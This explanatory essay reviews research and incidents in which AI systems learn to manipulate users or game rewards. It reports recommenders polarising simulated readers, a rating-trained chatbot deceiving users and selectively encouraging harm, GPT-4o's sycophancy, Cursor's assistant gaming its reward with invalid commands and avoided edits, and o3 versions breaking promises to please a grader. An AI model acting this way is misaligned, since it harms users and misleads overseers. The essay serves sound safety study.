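In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied systems that improve their results by changing the data they receive. A news recommender, for example, can raise its accuracy by predicting clicks better or by making its audience easier to predict. Krueger et al. call the incentive to make the audience easier to predict hidden if the training method does not lead the system to act on it.

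The simplest test was a game in which a system chooses each round whether to cooperate. Cooperating subtracts half a point from the current round's reward and adds a full point to the next, so it is worthwhile only for a system that looks ahead. Systems trained to maximise the current round's reward almost never cooperated, as intended.

The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a system and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the systems often cooperated, although the reward was the same as before. Copies that had cooperated earlier were receiving the benefits at selection time, so they were less likely to be replaced.

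In a simulated news service, adding this selection made predictions more accurate but also changed readers' interests faster and further. Readers who disliked the recommendations used the service less, and after a few hundred steps the audience usually consisted of a single type of reader. Krueger and colleagues had built both effects into the simulation, so the experiment shows only that the training method can strengthen them.

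The extra change appeared only in systems that were more than 60 per cent accurate. This looks like a threshold in capability, but the high accuracy may partly result from the change, because changing the readers also makes them easier to predict.

Companies do something similar to population-based training when they test several versions of a recommender for weeks and keep the one with the most engagement. If each user stays with one version throughout, and a version makes its users more engaged, the increase counts in that version's favor, even if it was trained only to predict the next click. Krueger and colleagues tried to remove this advantage by rotating the systems among copies of the environment, which worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

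### Simulated users who become more profitable

Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a recommender with reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to maximise a system's total reward over time. The recommender made 30 recommendations to each of five types of simulated user, choosing between left-wing, centrist and right-wing articles. Seeing an article from the opposing side made a partisan user more likely to click on articles from her own side.

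The recommender took roughly the first quarter of the session to identify left-wing users. It then mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on but which made them more partisan. For the second half, it mostly showed them left-wing articles, which they were now more likely to click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and showed centrists the kind of articles they already liked.

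A much cruder strategy earned similar rewards by recommending at random for the first ten steps and then sticking with whichever source had done best. The recommender still learned the polarising strategy each time the researchers retrained it, so an operator could not count on it to find the harmless one.

The result depends on the assumption that opposing articles make people more partisan. Kasirzadeh and Evans cite research in which this happened. But when Facebook showed people less content from like-minded sources in 2020, those people saw more from the other side and their attitudes did not detectably change.

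In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) looked for a way to detect such influence before a service releases a recommender. They trained a model on 7,500 simulated histories of ten choices each, then used it to predict how users' tastes would change under a new recommender. They compared these predictions with the users' original tastes and with the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations.

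The table shows the total engagement for the items users chose, measured first by their tastes at the time and then by each baseline. The penalised recommender maximised the sum of all three measures.

| | Tastes at the time | Original tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the next click | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
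| Long-run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Planning ahead raised engagement by 31 per cent, but what users chose would have been worth nothing to them judged by their original tastes. The next-click recommender also changed users considerably, which shows that a system can change its users even without an incentive to do so. The penalty kept users much closer to both baselines. Engagement was 30 per cent lower with the penalty than without it, a reduction that Carroll and colleagues describe as slight.

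They made users with certain tastes more predictable in the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded. The learned model also underestimated the problem. When they used it to train an unpenalised long-run recommender, it predicted a combined score of 7.17, but the true score was 3.36. It still ranked the penalised recommender higher, which may be enough for choosing between two versions but not for deciding whether either is safe.

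### Have recommenders made people more predictable?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that this kind of manipulation is already happening. He wrote that systems that maximise clicks make people more predictable by changing their preferences, and that they push users towards political extremes because people with extreme views are easier to predict.

A system that maximises only the next click would gain little by influencing its users. The argument is stronger for systems that maximise long-run engagement, and Kasirzadeh and Evans note that Facebook and other large platforms had begun to use reinforcement learning. Even then, a system would have to detect a small, slow change in people amid everything else that affects their clicks.

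The field evidence mostly suggests that recommender systems do not influence their users in this way. YouTube's recommendations were on average less partisan than what viewers chose for themselves. X's algorithm shifted opinions on current issues but did not change affective polarisation. When Facebook demoted borderline nudity, engagement did not fall, so people were apparently not staying engaged because of a stronger taste for it.

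Spotify's personalised podcast recommendations offer some support for Russell's argument, since they narrowed what each person played, and narrower listening is presumably easier to predict. But those recommendations were fixed in advance, so the system could not have learned to cause the narrowing.

None of these experiments directly measured whether people became more predictable. A service could test this by giving one random group a next-click recommender and another a long-run recommender for a year. It could then show both groups the same randomly chosen items and compare how accurately a newly trained model predicts their clicks. Russell's argument is a good account of what a long-run recommender might learn, but so far there is little evidence that it explains what has happened.

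### Chatbots trained on approval

A chatbot has far more ways to influence someone than a recommender does, because it writes its own messages. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of training a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with a small model that already had safety training, then repeatedly collected ratings from simulated users and retrained the model.

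Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The chatbot encouraged drug use and violence when users wanted support for them, and told users that failed bookings had succeeded. In one setting, only 2 per cent of users would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while behaving well with everyone else.

Most of this behaviour was not an attempt to change users. In the therapy setting, where the 2 per cent result came from, the chatbot had learned which users would approve of which replies. It gave a single reply and received a rating, so changing what the person would want later could not improve that rating.

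A setting about advice is closer to the two-step example. Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more users tried the harmful thing. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setting was unrealistic.

Attempts to prevent the harm only partly worked. Mixing in safety data helped little, even when it made up three-quarters of the training examples. Filtering out harmful conversations stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot then began talking users out of booking. On standard tests for flattery and toxicity, the chatbot that targeted 2 per cent of users scored about the same as the original.

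No real people took part in the study, so it cannot show how many would reward such behaviour. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three sets of human ratings and found only a weak preference for agreement. Raters chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points in the three sets, and the gap was often largest where agreeing was appropriate.

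But the gap varied widely around this average. When users made mistaken claims about moral or personal matters, it was 23.4 points among visitors to an open website for comparing chatbots and −2.3 points in a dataset designed to capture diverse values. Whether raters favor flattery therefore depends on who they are and what they are asked to judge.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it excessively flattering. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By 27 April it was clear that something was wrong, and that night staff changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

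The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that this change, combined with others such as changes to memory and the use of newer data, weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The company did not publish separate tests of each change.

OpenAI's checks before the release were misleading. The update did well on automated evaluations, none of which specifically measured flattery, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive results.

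The change in this episode came mainly from engineers, who altered the training rewards. The behaviour changed when they released the new model and reverted when they withdrew it. OpenAI does not describe retraining the model on people's reactions to the flattering version, and there was little time to do so.

But the episode did contain part of a feedback loop. Reactions to ChatGPT shaped the new version, and users' approval of that version helped it pass the final test. If OpenAI had kept it and trained the next model on ratings from people who enjoyed the flattery, the behaviour might have grown stronger, or users might have tired of it and rated it down. Four days of use was too short to show which would have happened.

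In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This could discourage flattery that people later regret. However, if a future model learned to maximise satisfaction over months, it could also do so by changing what satisfies people. The risk would depend on whether OpenAI used the long-term measure to train the model directly or only to check the results.

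### An assistant that retrains every five hours

Cursor, which makes programming tools, runs a much faster loop. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company trains its coding assistant on users' reactions and can release an improved version every five hours. In a test, the assistant's edits were 2.28 per cent more likely to remain in users' code, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies.

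The loop also produced unintended behavior at least twice. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the assistant gave an invalid command, so the assistant learned to give invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later, it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. The share of responses containing edits began to fall, and nothing in the reward would have stopped the decline. Engineers noticed it through monitoring and changed the reward.

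The second case is the clearest example so far of a live system drifting in one direction until its operators stepped in. The assistant's behaviour drifted, but there is no evidence that it changed what programmers wanted. Cursor's users could also judge the results fairly objectively by seeing whether the code worked, whereas people who ask a chatbot for personal advice often have no such check.

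### Reward-seeking that grows during training

A system might also learn a general habit of working out what will earn a reward and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that had no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents to give them opposite beliefs. One copy was taught that its grader (the automated system that scores its work) rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other was taught the reverse.

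Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, on a task that it could not finish without it. These are the shares that broke the promise:

| | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the belief grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In separate tests of coding style, the tendency to side with the grader also rose over several saved versions. This looks more like gradual growth than a jump, although the trend varied between tests.

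*Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to predict that reward-seeking takes over once training tasks become varied enough. The model describes how training selects between strategies, but it does not include feedback through users.

Højmark and colleagues also studied an automated grader rather than people, mostly on coding tasks. If a company trained such a model on users' approval, the model might treat each user as a grader to please. The worry is reasonable, but nobody has shown that this behavior carries over from coding tasks to conversations with people.

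### Would more capable systems cross a threshold?

The concern is that several parts of the loop could become stronger at once. Suppose loop gain is the product of three factors: how much of what a person sees comes from the system, how strongly that material changes the person's behaviour, and how closely the next version of the system follows the new behaviour. If the product is 0.8 today, strengthening each factor by 8 per cent would raise it to about 1.01. Small disturbances that used to die out would then grow, although a sudden jump would also require a second stable state.

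Faster updating is already happening, as Cursor shows. It makes any runaway growth much quicker, though it does not by itself raise the gain of each trip around the loop. At a gain of 1.01, a deviation takes almost nine years to grow a hundredfold with weekly retraining, but about three months with retraining every five hours. At a gain of 0.99, faster updating would only make deviations disappear sooner. If the loop depends on people changing their minds, it can't run much faster than they change them.

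There is also some evidence for **richer models of each user**. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 language models and found that placing a profile matching the user just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Conversations with a different person also raised it, so part of the effect came from having any personal context. This shows that models adapt to users, but it does not show that users change in response.

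A system that can take more kinds of action has more ways around a safeguard. Williams and colleagues' chatbot, for example, got around one by discouraging bookings instead of lying about them. A recommender that can only choose from existing videos has fewer options.

Planning further ahead encouraged manipulation in the two recommender simulations, but Williams and colleagues found no significant increase in harm when they trained chatbots to plan up to ten steps ahead. They attribute this to unstable training, so better training methods might give a different result.

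The weakest premise is that systems can change people strongly and lastingly enough to keep the loop growing. Most of the field experiments on feeds found small effects or none. Chatbots might be more persuasive, and one recent finding suggests how a loop could form. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports the effect named in its title, based on a comparison of agreeable and neutral chatbots. If people then turned to the chatbot more often, its developer would see engagement rise and might train the next version to be more agreeable still, but nobody has yet observed that whole cycle.

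### What could keep the loop weak

People react differently, so a tactic that works on one person may annoy another. This protects users from a system that treats everyone alike, but less so from one that can tell them apart, such as the chatbot that targeted 2 per cent of its users.

People can also leave. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who noticed the flattery and stopped using AI for emotional matters. Leaving protects them but does not necessarily weaken the loop. In Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, departures left an audience that was easier to predict, and the system then trained on that audience.

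Operators can test for problems and reverse them. OpenAI and Cursor both did, much faster than Facebook changed the weight of its angry reaction. But the problems at OpenAI and Cursor were fairly easy to notice. A slow change that users liked, or one that affected only a few of them, could pass the same tests that the flattering GPT-4o passed. To catch such changes, operators would need to follow the same people for months and look separately at those who seem most vulnerable.

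Better inference could also help people get what they say they want. If our viewer asks for fewer comedies, a capable system can interpret and follow the request, whereas an older recommender may respond only to her continued clicks on them. Some evidence comes from the language models that reordered YouTube's sidebar, which offered a wider range of political views when instructed to. Quanta Magazine (2020) describes a related proposal by Russell, in which machines would aim only to satisfy human preferences, remain uncertain about what those preferences are, and rely on people for guidance.

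That proposal must still handle preferences that change. Kasirzadeh and Evans discuss, as one remedy, rewarding a recommender according to a separate model of what the user likes, so that it gains nothing by changing her preferences. But if she became interested in politics for her own reasons, the system would keep recommending comedies until someone updated the model. If the system updated the model from her clicks, it could again gain by influencing what she clicked.
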